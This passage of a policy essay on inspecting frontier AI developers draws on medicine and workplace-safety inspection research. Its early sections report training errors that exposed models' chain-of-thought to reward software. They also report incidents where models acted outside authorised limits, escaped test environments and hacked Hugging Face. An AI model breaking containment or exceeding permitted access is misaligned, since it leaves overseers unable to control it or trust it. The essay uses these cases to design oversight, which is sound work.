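A workable rule is to treat a finding as a repeat if the same required control failed again and a proper fix the first time would have prevented it, whichever model it affects. In the MHRA's case of the missing safety reports, the inspectors similarly treated the finding as a repeat although the number of substances had doubled.

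Anthropic's training errors are a harder test of the rule. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise its models for their written reasoning (the "chain of thought"). In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the software that calculates rewards access to this reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

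An earlier, separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in a much smaller number of episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an article on the Alignment Forum. The two errors are separate findings if classified by technical cause, but under the rule above the classification depends on dates. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview after it discovered the first error, the second is a recurrence, because a proper fix would have included a search for other ways the reasoning could leak. If that training was already under way when it discovered the first error, Anthropic failed to check widely enough, and that failure belongs with the original finding.

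Such a search could have taken little effort. The article suggests checking the exact input to the reward software in 100 random episodes. With 8% of episodes affected, that sample would almost certainly have included at least one of them. The same sample would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rare errors, the article proposes changing the reasoning automatically and checking whether the reward changes too.

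The error that affected three models should count as one finding, because one fix would have dealt with all three cases. The register can record the number of models affected to show the error's extent. The grade should reflect how much harm the error did, but the evidence on this is unclear. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, and according to the article, the company was not relying heavily on this safeguard.

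Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a response that resembled a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) plan. The company froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month from April, rebuilt the software behind them, and required every repaired environment to be certified again before use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for various problems. It also admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. An inspector would want to re-examine that weakness first, because the new checks depend on the same kind of human judgement.

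### Who owns the fix

The article suggests that the training errors may have happened because many teams built environments and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them hid the reasoning. Each CAPA plan therefore needs an owner with authority over every team involved, usually an executive. If the owner leaves or the company reorganises, a successor should accept the plan in writing. Retiring a model can complete a corrective action that concerned only that model, but the preventive action stays open as long as the company uses the process that failed.

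Responsibility for fixing a finding is harder to assign when a contractor is involved. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic named the partner in the first three as Irregular. A developer could reasonably argue that the partner should fix its own environment. But under the MHRA's guidance on clinical trials, a company must obtain a proper plan from the contractor, and merely reporting that it told the contractor about the finding is not enough.

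Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including checking that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation. An inspector would ask how Anthropic knows that its partners follow these practices. The developer should be responsible for the finding, because it decides who gets the model, and the plan should list the partner's actions with their own dates.

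Without an inspectorate, follow-up depends on what the company chooses to answer. In August, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic about its incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs, said how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, or committed to safeguards that would guarantee no recurrence. No company could honestly give that guarantee, but an inspector could have read the logs, whereas Casar could only ask again and set a new deadline.

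### What to record and what to publish

AI already has public lists of incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in one of them, with an AI-written summary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving and wants companies to track such cases systematically. A regulator needs a different register, because a company can breach a requirement without causing an incident, and a list of incidents does not show whether anyone fixed the cause. Old entries also need correcting. The OECD's summary dates Anthropic's incidents to between April and July, but Anthropic has since disclosed one from January.

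For each finding, the regulator's register should record the requirement, the grade, both codes, the models affected and the owner. It should also hold the due date of each action, the evidence inspectors saw, the result of the later check, and a link to any earlier finding of the same kind. The public statistics could then be short:

- findings by grade and by type of process;
- actions completed on time, late and still overdue;
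- findings re-examined and findings that recurred, as numbers as well as a rate;
- how long, or how many times, the fixes had been in use.

The MHRA publishes anonymised statistics on its pharmacovigilance inspections and names companies only when it issues an infringement notice. Anyone can request the inspection reports under freedom of information law. With only five developers, anonymity would protect very little, so the AI regulator might as well publish the figures by company.

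Naming companies with overdue critical findings should deter neglect, since customers, investors and prospective employees can react. Publication also warns other companies. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment. By then Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about six months.

Publishing findings may make companies less candid. A root-cause analysis is useful only if staff write down what they think happened, and they will write less if they expect it to appear in a newspaper. Companies would also contest every grade. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did about the attack on Hugging Face. The company also let outside researchers examine the evidence over six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging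 Face* (2026) reports that the company's account ran to 37 pages and the researchers' to 91. Companies might disclose less if a regulator punished such openness with harsher publicity.

Explanations published quickly can also be less accurate. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and its behaviour reckless.

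The regulator can keep most of the benefit by publishing the finding but not the records of the investigation. It would name the company, describe the failure and its grade within weeks, and add the cause once the company had established it. Later it would report whether the fix had worked. It would keep staff messages, interview notes and drafts confidential, and would withhold details that could help an attacker until the company had fixed the weakness or a set deadline had passed. It should also note in the entry if the company found and reported the problem itself.

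Inspection statistics need to come out faster for AI than they do for medicines. The latest report listed under the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present* covers the year to March 2022 and appeared in September 2023. An AI regulator could avoid this delay by updating its register whenever it opens or closes a finding.

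## Whether inspections improve compliance in medicines

Changes over the years in the number of faults inspectors find are a poor guide to whether compliance is improving, because the number found on a visit also depends on which companies the inspectors choose, what they examine and how hard they look. This applies to the counts that the MHRA has published for its pharmacovigilance inspections since 2009.

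### What the MHRA's counts measure

The table gives averages per inspection for eight of those years. The totals for 2014–15 come from *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published*, a trade news item, and the rest from the MHRA's annual reports.

| Year to March | Inspections | Critical | Major | Minor | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 110 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
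| 2012–13 | 55 (results for 54) | 0.33 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 2013–14 | 56 | 0.34 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 2014–15 | 48 | 0.56 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 2015–16 | 35 | 0.31 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 2018–19 | 18 | 0.22 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| 2019–20 | 22 | 0.23 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 0.19 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

In its report for 2010–11, the MHRA observed that findings per inspection had fallen significantly since 2006. They rose by about 40% over the next four years, then fell almost to their 2010–11 level by 2021–22. Critical findings quadrupled and then fell by two-thirds. Comparing two years could therefore suggest either that inspection works or that it doesn't, depending on the years chosen.

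The mix of companies inspected changed throughout. Companies the MHRA had never inspected before made up 18% of those it visited in 2012–13, 29% in 2014–15 (MHRA, 2015) and half in 2018–19. The agency also looks for companies whose medicines need special safeguards, and it accepted in its 2019–20 report that this may be one reason inspectors find so many faults in risk management. The number of visits can also change abruptly. QbD Group's *A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics*, a consultancy's summary, gives only 17 for 2022–23, about half the previous year's total.

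What inspectors examine can matter even more. In 2018–19 the MHRA inspected nine companies that sold biological medicines, which can vary from batch to batch and therefore need extra checks for new risks. Inspectors examined those checks at only five of the companies, and all five got a major finding because their checks did not meet the special rules for these products. A failure rate based on all nine companies would be just over half, but it would count the four whose checks were not examined as having passed.

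Changes in the rules have a similar effect. New pharmacovigilance law took effect in July 2012, and inspectors began to record more faults in companies' master files. A company could have received a new finding without changing its practices.

In 2020–21 the MHRA switched to narrower inspections, and the average number of findings fell from 5.8 to 3.8. The narrower scope probably explains the drop, because companies are very unlikely to have become a third more compliant in a year. The average rose again in 2021–22, when inspectors spent more of their time on safety studies and special safeguards. The MHRA suggests that companies had less experience of these areas.

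Compliance can also appear to decline when an inspectorate invests in training. FDA investigators with more training find more breaches, according to the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing.

Comparing the same companies before and after a visit seems to avoid these problems, but it can overstate the effect of inspection when the companies were chosen because of an unusually bad result, since such a result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In 2010–11 the MHRA returned to 21 companies because of earlier critical findings and recorded five critical findings, so at least 16 of the companies now had none. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. Even after the improvement, the return visits produced critical findings at twice the rate of routine inspections.

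### Decay between visits

A better test would follow many plants over a long period and measure how their compliance changes with time since the last inspection. Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, did this with FDA records of drug plants around the world. They studied operational routines, the steps that staff are supposed to repeat exactly so that every batch of medicine is the same. Staff at many plants followed these routines less closely as time passed, and an FDA inspection halted the decline. The decline was much greater at some plants than at others.

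Mergers also appeared to worsen plants' compliance, whereas acquisitions appeared to improve it. Anand suggests an explanation in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*. After a merger, people argue over who is in charge and worry about their jobs. In an acquisition, a healthier company usually buys a weaker one and may bring better quality controls.

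The Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014) includes a commentary by Richard Manning, of the consultancy Bates White, on the study. He notes that compliance slipped less at companies with several factories than at those with one. He also regrets that the data allowed no comparisons beyond the United States and Europe, at a time when drug manufacturing was growing quickly in Asia.

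A more basic weakness is that the researchers could see a plant's compliance only when FDA investigators inspected it. An investigator who returns after three years has more records to read than one who returns after a year, and may find more faults even if staff were equally careful throughout. A plant inspected at a low point would also tend to look better at the next inspection, even if the first one had no effect.

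The FDA's choice of when to return probably biases the results in the other direction. If it goes back soonest to the plants it worries about, short gaps between visits will be associated with bad results, which would hide decay. The study found decay anyway, which is some reassurance. On balance, the study is good evidence that compliance slips between visits, and weaker evidence that visits restore it.

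### When the inspectors stayed at home

During the pandemic, the FDA stopped most of its foreign inspections for reasons unrelated to how well factories were run, which seemed to offer a chance to settle whether inspections improve compliance. Emily Cuddy, Yun Peng Lu and David Ridley examined the agency's monthly inspections from 2012 to 2022. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that in 2022 foreign inspections were still 79% below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35% below.

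Travel restrictions explain only part of this. Ridley says in *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections of Foreign Drug Manufacturers*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, that Mexico reopened to travellers in 2020 but the FDA inspected no drug factory there until 2022. The FDA's budget and staff had not shrunk, and its investigators were again spending as many days on inspections as before, but they were visiting fewer factories.

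In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in "official action indicated", the FDA's worst classification. By 2021 both shares had doubled, but the FDA had also changed which factories it inspected. Those it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it did not. Eglovitch reports that the researchers consider this the probable explanation, so the increase does not necessarily mean that factories got worse while they went uninspected.

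Choosing factories by their history may not fully explain the doubling. Suppose that 30% of factories with a bad history fail an inspection, compared with 5% of the others. If factories with a bad history go from 20% of visits to 40%, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 15%, well short of doubling. With that shift, the rate would double only if the other factories almost never failed. The FDA may also have responded to new complaints, or standards may really have fallen.

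The pandemic can't show whether inspections improve compliance, because when inspections stopped, inspectors also stopped measuring compliance. Cuddy and colleagues did find that compliance tended to be poorer when more time had passed since the last inspection, which agrees with the earlier study of decay. Learning more would require a measure that doesn't depend on inspectors. For example, a laboratory could test medicines from factories that were due for inspection in spring 2020 and compare them with medicines from similar factories that the FDA had inspected just before the pandemic. Lockdowns disrupted both groups, so a difference between them would be more informative than the national totals.

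### How soon to go back

If compliance decays, an inspectorate has to decide how much decay to accept before inspecting again. *A Dynamic Model for GMP Compliance and Regulatory Science* (Bao, Buhay and Zheng, 2024) describes this decay with equations. In the model, the wish to cut costs lowers a drug company's compliance, while fear of the regulator, which fades with time, raises it. Any action by the regulator, from an inspection to a court case, restores that fear at once, and compliance then recovers gradually.

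A simpler version keeps only the decay. Let the gap be a company's distance from full compliance, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the gap is 10 just after a visit, because no visit puts everything right, and would settle at 50 if inspectors never came back. Each year the gap grows at a rate equal to half of the distance it still has to go. After t years it is

gap = 50 − 40e^(−0.5t)

The 40 is the distance from 10 to 50, and e^(−0.5t) is the share of that distance still left. Half the distance is left when t is ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 years, which puts the gap at 30. An inspectorate that would not accept a gap above 30 would have to return within about 17 months.

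All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the equivalents for a frontier developer. Drift could easily be faster there than at a drug factory, because a developer changes its models, testing software and teams so often. The finding about mergers suggests that such upheaval weakens routines. If drift were four times as fast, with 2 instead of 0.5 in the formula, the gap would reach 30 after only about four months.

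| Time between visits | Slow drift: gap just before the next visit | Slow drift: average gap | Fast drift: gap just before the next visit | Fast drift: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 12 | 26 | 19 |
| 6 months | 19 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 year | 26 | 19 | 45 | 33 |
| 2 years | 35 | 25 | 49 | 40 |
| 3 years | 41 | 29 | 50 | 43 |

A fast-drifting company visited every year has a larger average gap than a slow-drifting one visited every three years. Inspectors would have to visit the fast-drifting company every three months to match what yearly visits achieve at the slow-drifting one. The table also shows diminishing returns. At the slow-drifting company, going from one visit every three years to one a year cuts the average gap by about 11 points, but going from one visit a year to two cuts it by only four more.

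A company's own checks can also keep the gap small. If they halved the fast drift, the gap would take eight months to reach 30 instead of four. Siemsen and his colleagues suggest mock inspections that involve senior managers, and regular reviews of compliance figures. The quality of each visit matters too. In the slow-drift case, if a superficial visit left the gap at 20 instead of 10, the next would be due after about 10 months instead of 17. A programme of very short visits could therefore need many more of them.

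The simple formula is based on gradual drift, but a reorganisation or a new model could cause a gap within a week. Siemsen recommends an inspection after every plant merger. Similarly, an AI inspectorate would visit after a developer merges two safety teams or replaces the software that scores its tests, regardless of when the next routine visit is due.

Bao and colleagues also simulated 100 companies at once. With a moderate number of regulatory actions, spreading them out worked better than taking several at the same time. With 300 actions, acting against five companies at a time instead of one lowered average compliance from 37 to 29, on a scale where 50 is full compliance and 20 is marginal. Publicity also helped. When three-quarters of companies learned from each action instead of a quarter, the regulator needed about 79% fewer actions to reach the same average compliance.

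These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that a regulator's action prompts a company to improve its compliance, so they cannot be evidence that it does. An average also hides when gaps in compliance occur, which is what matters most at an AI developer, because a large gap in the week of a release could do more damage than the same gap in a quiet month.

An inspectorate could start to estimate the real rate of drift by varying the time between visits at random. It might re-examine some processes after six months and others after 12, checking the same number of records each time so that a longer gap would not automatically produce more findings.

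### Shortages after a bad result

Better compliance matters only if it leads to better medicines. Shortages of a factory's medicines are one sign of trouble there. An FDA task force attributed 62% of the drug shortages from 2013 to 2017 to quality problems. Critics of the FDA have blamed inspections for shortages, because a factory that has to stop and make repairs produces less. In 2016 the GAO found that medicines from the factories with the worst inspection results tended to run short soon afterwards.

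Wang, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, reached the opposite conclusion by combining about 20 years of FDA inspection results with shortage records from the University of Utah's drug information service. According to *Study: Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages* (Koon, 2025), they found that factories graded "voluntary action indicated" were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage in the next 12 months, and those graded "official action indicated" were 96.4% less likely.

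A badly run factory is more likely both to fail its inspection and to run out of medicine, so in a simple comparison, failed inspections would appear to cause shortages that were coming anyway. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, which affect the grade a factory receives but affect shortages only through that grade. Suppose factories were assigned strict or lenient investigators by chance. The two groups of factories would be equally well run on average, so if those with strict investigators later had fewer shortages, the stricter grades would be the likely reason.

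The method depends on the instrument affecting the outcome only through the grade, which nobody can fully prove. Its results also apply mainly to borderline factories, whose grade depended on which investigator inspected them, and we can learn little from them about the worst factories, which any investigator would have failed.

The effect is so large that it calls for caution. If ten factories in a hundred would otherwise have had a shortage, a 96.4% reduction would leave fewer than one, and few interventions work that well. Wang and colleagues also note that the FDA gives its worst grade very rarely, which leaves few cases from which to estimate that grade's effect. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than the exact figures, partly because the benefit grew with the severity of the grade.

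Stomberg's earlier study, *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity* (2016), suggests the opposite. He found that shortage rates were significantly related to the number of FDA inspections and citations, for tablets as well as injections. He suggested that the industry might be moving to a higher standard, causing temporary shortages, but advised caution because other factors were probably involved. For example, falling standards could increase both citations and shortages. Wang and colleagues designed their analysis to deal with this problem, so their result deserves more weight.

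A company must respond to "official action indicated" but can choose how to handle the milder grade. Since the worse grade was followed by the larger improvement, much of the benefit probably comes from the repairs companies make afterwards rather than from the visit itself. Anand concludes that investigators should not withhold a deserved grade for fear of causing a shortage. AI inspectors will hear a similar argument for withholding a critical finding when it threatens to interrupt a widely used service.

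### Factories that passed

Some factories pass an inspection while making dangerous products. Kaiser Health News' *When Medicine Makes Patients Sicker* matched FDA recall notices with inspection records from 2013 to October 2018. It found 65 factories that recalled nearly 300 products within 12 months of passing an inspection.

The worst case was a Florida factory run by PharmaTech, which made a liquid stool softener that hospitals gave to patients of all ages. FDA investigators inspected it in March 2016 and cited no faults. The month before, a children's hospital in Texas had diagnosed three infections with an unusual bacterium in one week, having seen none the previous year. Its staff took months to trace the infections to the stool softener. FDA investigators returned to the factory that summer for 36 days and found the bacterium in the water used to make the product. They concluded that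 it had been getting into the factory's medicines since 2015.

By then the infection had spread to at least 63 people in 12 states, with another 45 suspected cases. Two families sued, one after a baby's death, and PharmaTech denied liability. The bacterium was almost certainly in the water during the March inspection too, but investigators didn't know to look for it until the summer. Someone inspecting an AI developer could similarly miss a fault if they check the developer's records without hearing from outside researchers or the developer's customers.

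It is harder to say how often this happens. The FDA told Kaiser Health News that a recall does not mean an inspection failed, since some recalls have nothing to do with poor manufacturing. The 300 products were also only about 4% of the 8,000 or so medicines that companies recalled in the period. Nobody can tell whether 4% is high or low without knowing what share of all medicines came from factories that had recently passed an inspection. If the share was 20%, medicines from those factories were recalled less often than average, but if it was 2%, they were recalled more often.

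The same investigation found 70 factories that the FDA had cited for the same violation at least four times in ten years, and more than a third of them had recalled a product at some point. These factories are evidence against the idea that an inspection restores compliance, since detecting the fault was not enough. At the time, the agency could not order a drug recall, and a manufacturing citation carried no fine.

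### Compliance, product quality and patient harm

These studies give the most support to the claim about compliance. Compliance declines between visits, and inspections probably stop the decline for a while, but the evidence comes mostly from the inspectors' own records and from a small group of researchers. Anand worked on the decay and shortage studies, Siemsen on the decay study and the study of repeat visits to medical device plants, and Ball on the device and shortage studies. All three studies used FDA data, so a flaw in how the agency records inspections could affect them all.

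None of these studies examined pharmacovigilance, the closer model for AI, and it is not known whether judgement decays in the same way as factory routine. The MHRA's counts cannot be used to answer this question, and its few recurrence cases show only that some companies fail to fix a fault even when they know inspectors will return.

The evidence on product quality is thinner. Shortages are an indirect measure, since more than a third of them had causes other than quality. Recalls are a more direct measure, and the device study found that their number depended on whether an investigator was new to the plant. That suggests inspections affect quality, but the study compared inspections with each other, not with having no inspection.

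Ridley points out that the FDA inspects drug factories but does not test their drugs, and argues for much more testing. The US Department of Defense and some private health providers already use independent laboratory tests to choose their suppliers. The test results could show whether factories make better medicines after an inspection, without relying on an inspector's opinion.

Nobody has shown that inspections reduce harm to patients, and doing so would currently be very hard. According to Kaiser Health News, no US government agency tracks illnesses from contaminated medicines unless they are part of a major outbreak among hospital patients. Ridley cites four deaths from imported eye drops in 2023 and 81 from adulterated heparin, a blood thinner, in 2008. The FDA was inspecting few foreign factories in both years. But two disasters cannot establish that the low number of inspections was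 the cause, and there is no comparable list of disasters that inspectors prevented.

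## What randomised studies of inspection in other industries show

Medicines regulators choose which factories to inspect, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it. Workplace safety regulators in the United States have sometimes picked workplaces at random instead, so researchers could measure the effect of inspection by comparing workplaces that differed mainly in whether they were picked. The Gujarat experiment also used random assignment, but it tested ways of choosing and paying auditors.

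Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told the US Congress that the targeting of inspections and the usual recovery after a bad year distort simple comparisons of workplaces, as they do in medicines. Record-keeping also distorts them, because inspectors often tell companies to keep fuller records, and recorded injuries can then rise even if fewer people get hurt. After the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled.

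Random selection deals with targeting and recovery but not record-keeping, because inspection changes the records. Researchers therefore also need a measure that inspectors don't influence.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others of similar size in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a company no new reason to record claims differently.

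The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and their injury costs were 26% lower (8% to 51%). Inspections therefore seem to have helped, but the true effects could be much smaller than these estimates or about twice as large. Levine told Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimate for sales was imprecise, though, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 8%.

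The study was also not fully randomised. CLEAR, a US Department of Labor initiative that reviews research, points out that the researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn but not the full list it drew them from. They therefore built the comparison group by matching, and it may have included firms that Cal/OSHA had drawn but never inspected. CLEAR rated the evidence as moderate for this reason, though it was partly reassured that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

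### The federal lottery

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study by the same three researchers, used the full lists from an OSHA programme that identified the workplaces with the highest injury rates each year. Local offices entered how many workplaces they could inspect, and software picked that many at random. The main sample covers 16,141 entries on the lists from 2001 to 2010, and some workplaces appear more than once.

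In the study's online appendix, Johnson and colleagues report that being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries, meaning those that kept somebody off work, by about 3.5%. This understates the effect of an inspection, because by the fourth year inspectors had visited only 78% of the workplaces the software picked under the programme, and had also visited 28% of those it passed over. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

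The adjustment assumes that being picked affected injuries only through the inspection. That is plausible here, since OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector turned up unannounced.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder of the study, summarises an earlier analysis that followed the researchers' published plan and found that being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%. The p-value was 0.07, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". It estimated that each inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries, a figure that is low partly because it doesn't adjust for inspections in the comparison group.

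Inspections seem to be good value even at the lower figure. Johnson and colleagues estimate that one serious injury costs society about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on repairs.

### Targeting by harm or by benefit

OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). Because they inspect so few, the 2023 study also simulated different ways of choosing which workplaces to inspect. The researchers trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. They trained the models on half of the randomised sample, tested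 them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

The two predictions can lead inspectors to different factories. Suppose one factory is expected to have 20 serious injuries, of which an inspection would prevent 5%, and another is expected to have 10, of which an inspection would prevent 30%. An inspector who targets expected harm would visit the first factory and prevent one injury, while one who targets expected benefit would visit the second and prevent three.

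In the simulation, targeting by expected benefit prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices, with the same number of inspections. Targeting by expected harm did nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

Expected harm is probably the better guide in practice for choosing which workplaces to inspect, because a regulator can check the prediction. Johnson and colleagues compared predicted injuries with later injuries at uninspected workplaces, and their model explained about 70% of the variation. Nobody can check the predicted benefit for a single workplace, because nobody can observe that workplace both with and without an inspection. When the researchers looked only at the lists from 2007 to 2010, targeting by expected harm did at least as well as targeting by expected benefit.

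Targeting by benefit also creates a bad incentive. A company that ignores inspectors would show little improvement after a visit, so inspectors would stop coming. An AI inspectorate could still use expected benefit to choose between two processes with similar risk scores. It could inspect the one where inspectors were more likely to learn something new, and wait until the follow-up visit to check a known fault that the company was already repairing.

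Both simulated methods use predictions, while OSHA relied on past injury rates. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that past rates lead inspectors to many firms that already comply. Past rates also miss firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards haven't yet caused grave harm. Severe AI risks mostly haven't caused grave harm yet, so a developer's clean record should count for little.

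### Weaker results

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) studied the same federal programme using a regression-discontinuity design. OSHA put workplaces on its main list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should have been much alike, except that those above it were about 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected. For workplaces near the cutoff, this comes close to a lottery.

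Li and Singleton found that an inspection reduced injuries by about 20% in the following calendar year, counting only injuries that led to time off work, restricted duties or a transfer. They found no effect in later years. The benefit was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services. In the 2007 data alone, the effect was small and not statistically significant. The 20% figure applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, but the effect's short duration is a reason not to rely on the five-year benefit in California.

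A Canadian trial found no benefit from inspection. In their Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) give its results for 1,402 firms after an average of 21 months. Firms picked for inspection had 4% more injuries than the others, with an interval from 10% fewer to 21% more. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, compares two randomised studies, one that found a positive effect and one that found none. In the study that found none, firms outside the programme were much more likely to have had a recent inspection anyway. That fits the Canadian trial, in which 22% of the comparison group received other inspections or investigations.

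Mischke and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence low or very low. Of the 23 studies they found, only two were randomised, and six recorded opinions rather than effects. They concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term. Li and Singleton found the reverse. But the long-term conclusion rests on only two studies, the Californian comparison of 818 firms and a study of crashes at trucking companies. The disagreement is therefore between a few studies, and nobody yet knows how long the benefit lasts.

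There is even less evidence from health care. Another Cochrane review, *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), found only two studies good enough to include and rated the certainty of the evidence from both as very low.

The first was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals. After two years, the inspected hospitals' average score for compliance with accreditation standards had risen from 48% to 78%, while the other hospitals' average stayed at 43%. Eight separate indicators of the quality of care showed a median improvement of just 2.4%, and only one was clearly better in the inspected hospitals. The trial did not measure deaths or other effects on patients' health.

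The second study tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in English hospitals. Infections were already falling when an inspection programme began, and the programme did not make them fall faster.

A more recent trial in Norway was also discouraging. In *Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools*, researchers randomly assigned home-care services in 96 municipalities to an inspection, a workshop with inspectors, or neither. Neither the inspections nor the workshops improved working conditions. Later results, published in 2024, showed no clear effect on employees' health or sick leave, but the sick-leave estimate was too imprecise to rule out that inspections halved the number of days or increased it by more than half.

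### What makes an inspection work

A visit could reduce injuries because the company repairs a fault, because the inspector explains something, or because managers start paying attention. Levine accepts that the Californian results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most studies that try to distinguish between them are not randomised.

The evidence on penalties is mixed. Mischke and colleagues found that inspections with citations or more penalties might reduce injuries or improve compliance at small firms in the short term, but not in the longer term. Li and Singleton describe an older study in which citations were followed by a 23% fall in days lost to injury at larger plants, though some of that fall may have been the usual recovery from a bad year. In Gujarat, the plants that faced the harshest penalties cut pollution most, but the experiment didn't vary the penalties. It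 is reasonable to believe that penalties help, but no trial has compared otherwise identical inspections with and without them.

There is slightly better evidence for giving companies specific findings. Mischke and colleagues think focused inspections could work better than general ones. Companies can act on a finding about an unguarded machine more easily than on general advice, and Li and Singleton's result for manufacturing is consistent with this. But none of the studies in the review described in any detail what inspectors looked at or told the company, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

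The effect of expecting another visit is harder to assess. In the studies that Mischke and colleagues reviewed, follow-up inspections produced better compliance than the average inspection. Longer and more frequent inspections probably did not improve compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from drug factories that compliance slips between visits. Diminishing returns may be one reason, because one of the comparisons was between a firm's sixth inspection and later ones.

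Johnson and colleagues also tested whether a higher risk of inspection made workplaces safer when no inspector came. They found no effect. But the cutoff changed from year to year and depended on injury rates from two years earlier, so managers could hardly have known that their risk had risen. A frontier developer would know that inspectors were coming back, and might behave differently.

### From frequent injuries to rare harms

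The federal study could detect a 9% change because injuries were common. The thousands of workplaces that the software did not select averaged about 4.6 serious injuries a year each. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would oversee only a few companies and try to prevent harms that may never have happened at any of them.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a severe harm in any year, and inspection halves that chance. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need this many years of company experience in each group:

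years = 7.84 × (0.01 + 0.005) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

The figure 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and the chosen chance of detecting a real effect. With five developers, it would take nearly 1,900 years to collect enough data for both groups, so no evaluation will show directly that AI inspections prevent catastrophes.

Frontier AI developers are also far larger than the Californian firms, which had an average of 34 employees. An inspector could see much of a firm that size in a day, and the owner might fix a fault that week. Many AI safety failures concern judgement, staffing and pressure to release a model, which have more in common with the management of a home-care service than with a missing machine guard. The results from health and home care are weaker than those from factories. This pattern comes from only a few studies, but it is a reason not to expect a 9% improvement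 at an AI developer.

AI inspections might also do more than these studies suggest. The lottery studies compared inspected and uninspected workplaces, but every employer knew that inspectors existed, so the studies could not measure the benefit of the inspectorate's existence. Much of the effect on a frontier developer could come before the first visit, as staff put their records in order. To measure this early effect, the inspectorate would have to collect figures from developers before inspections begin, and even then a change could have other causes.

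### Evaluating AI inspections

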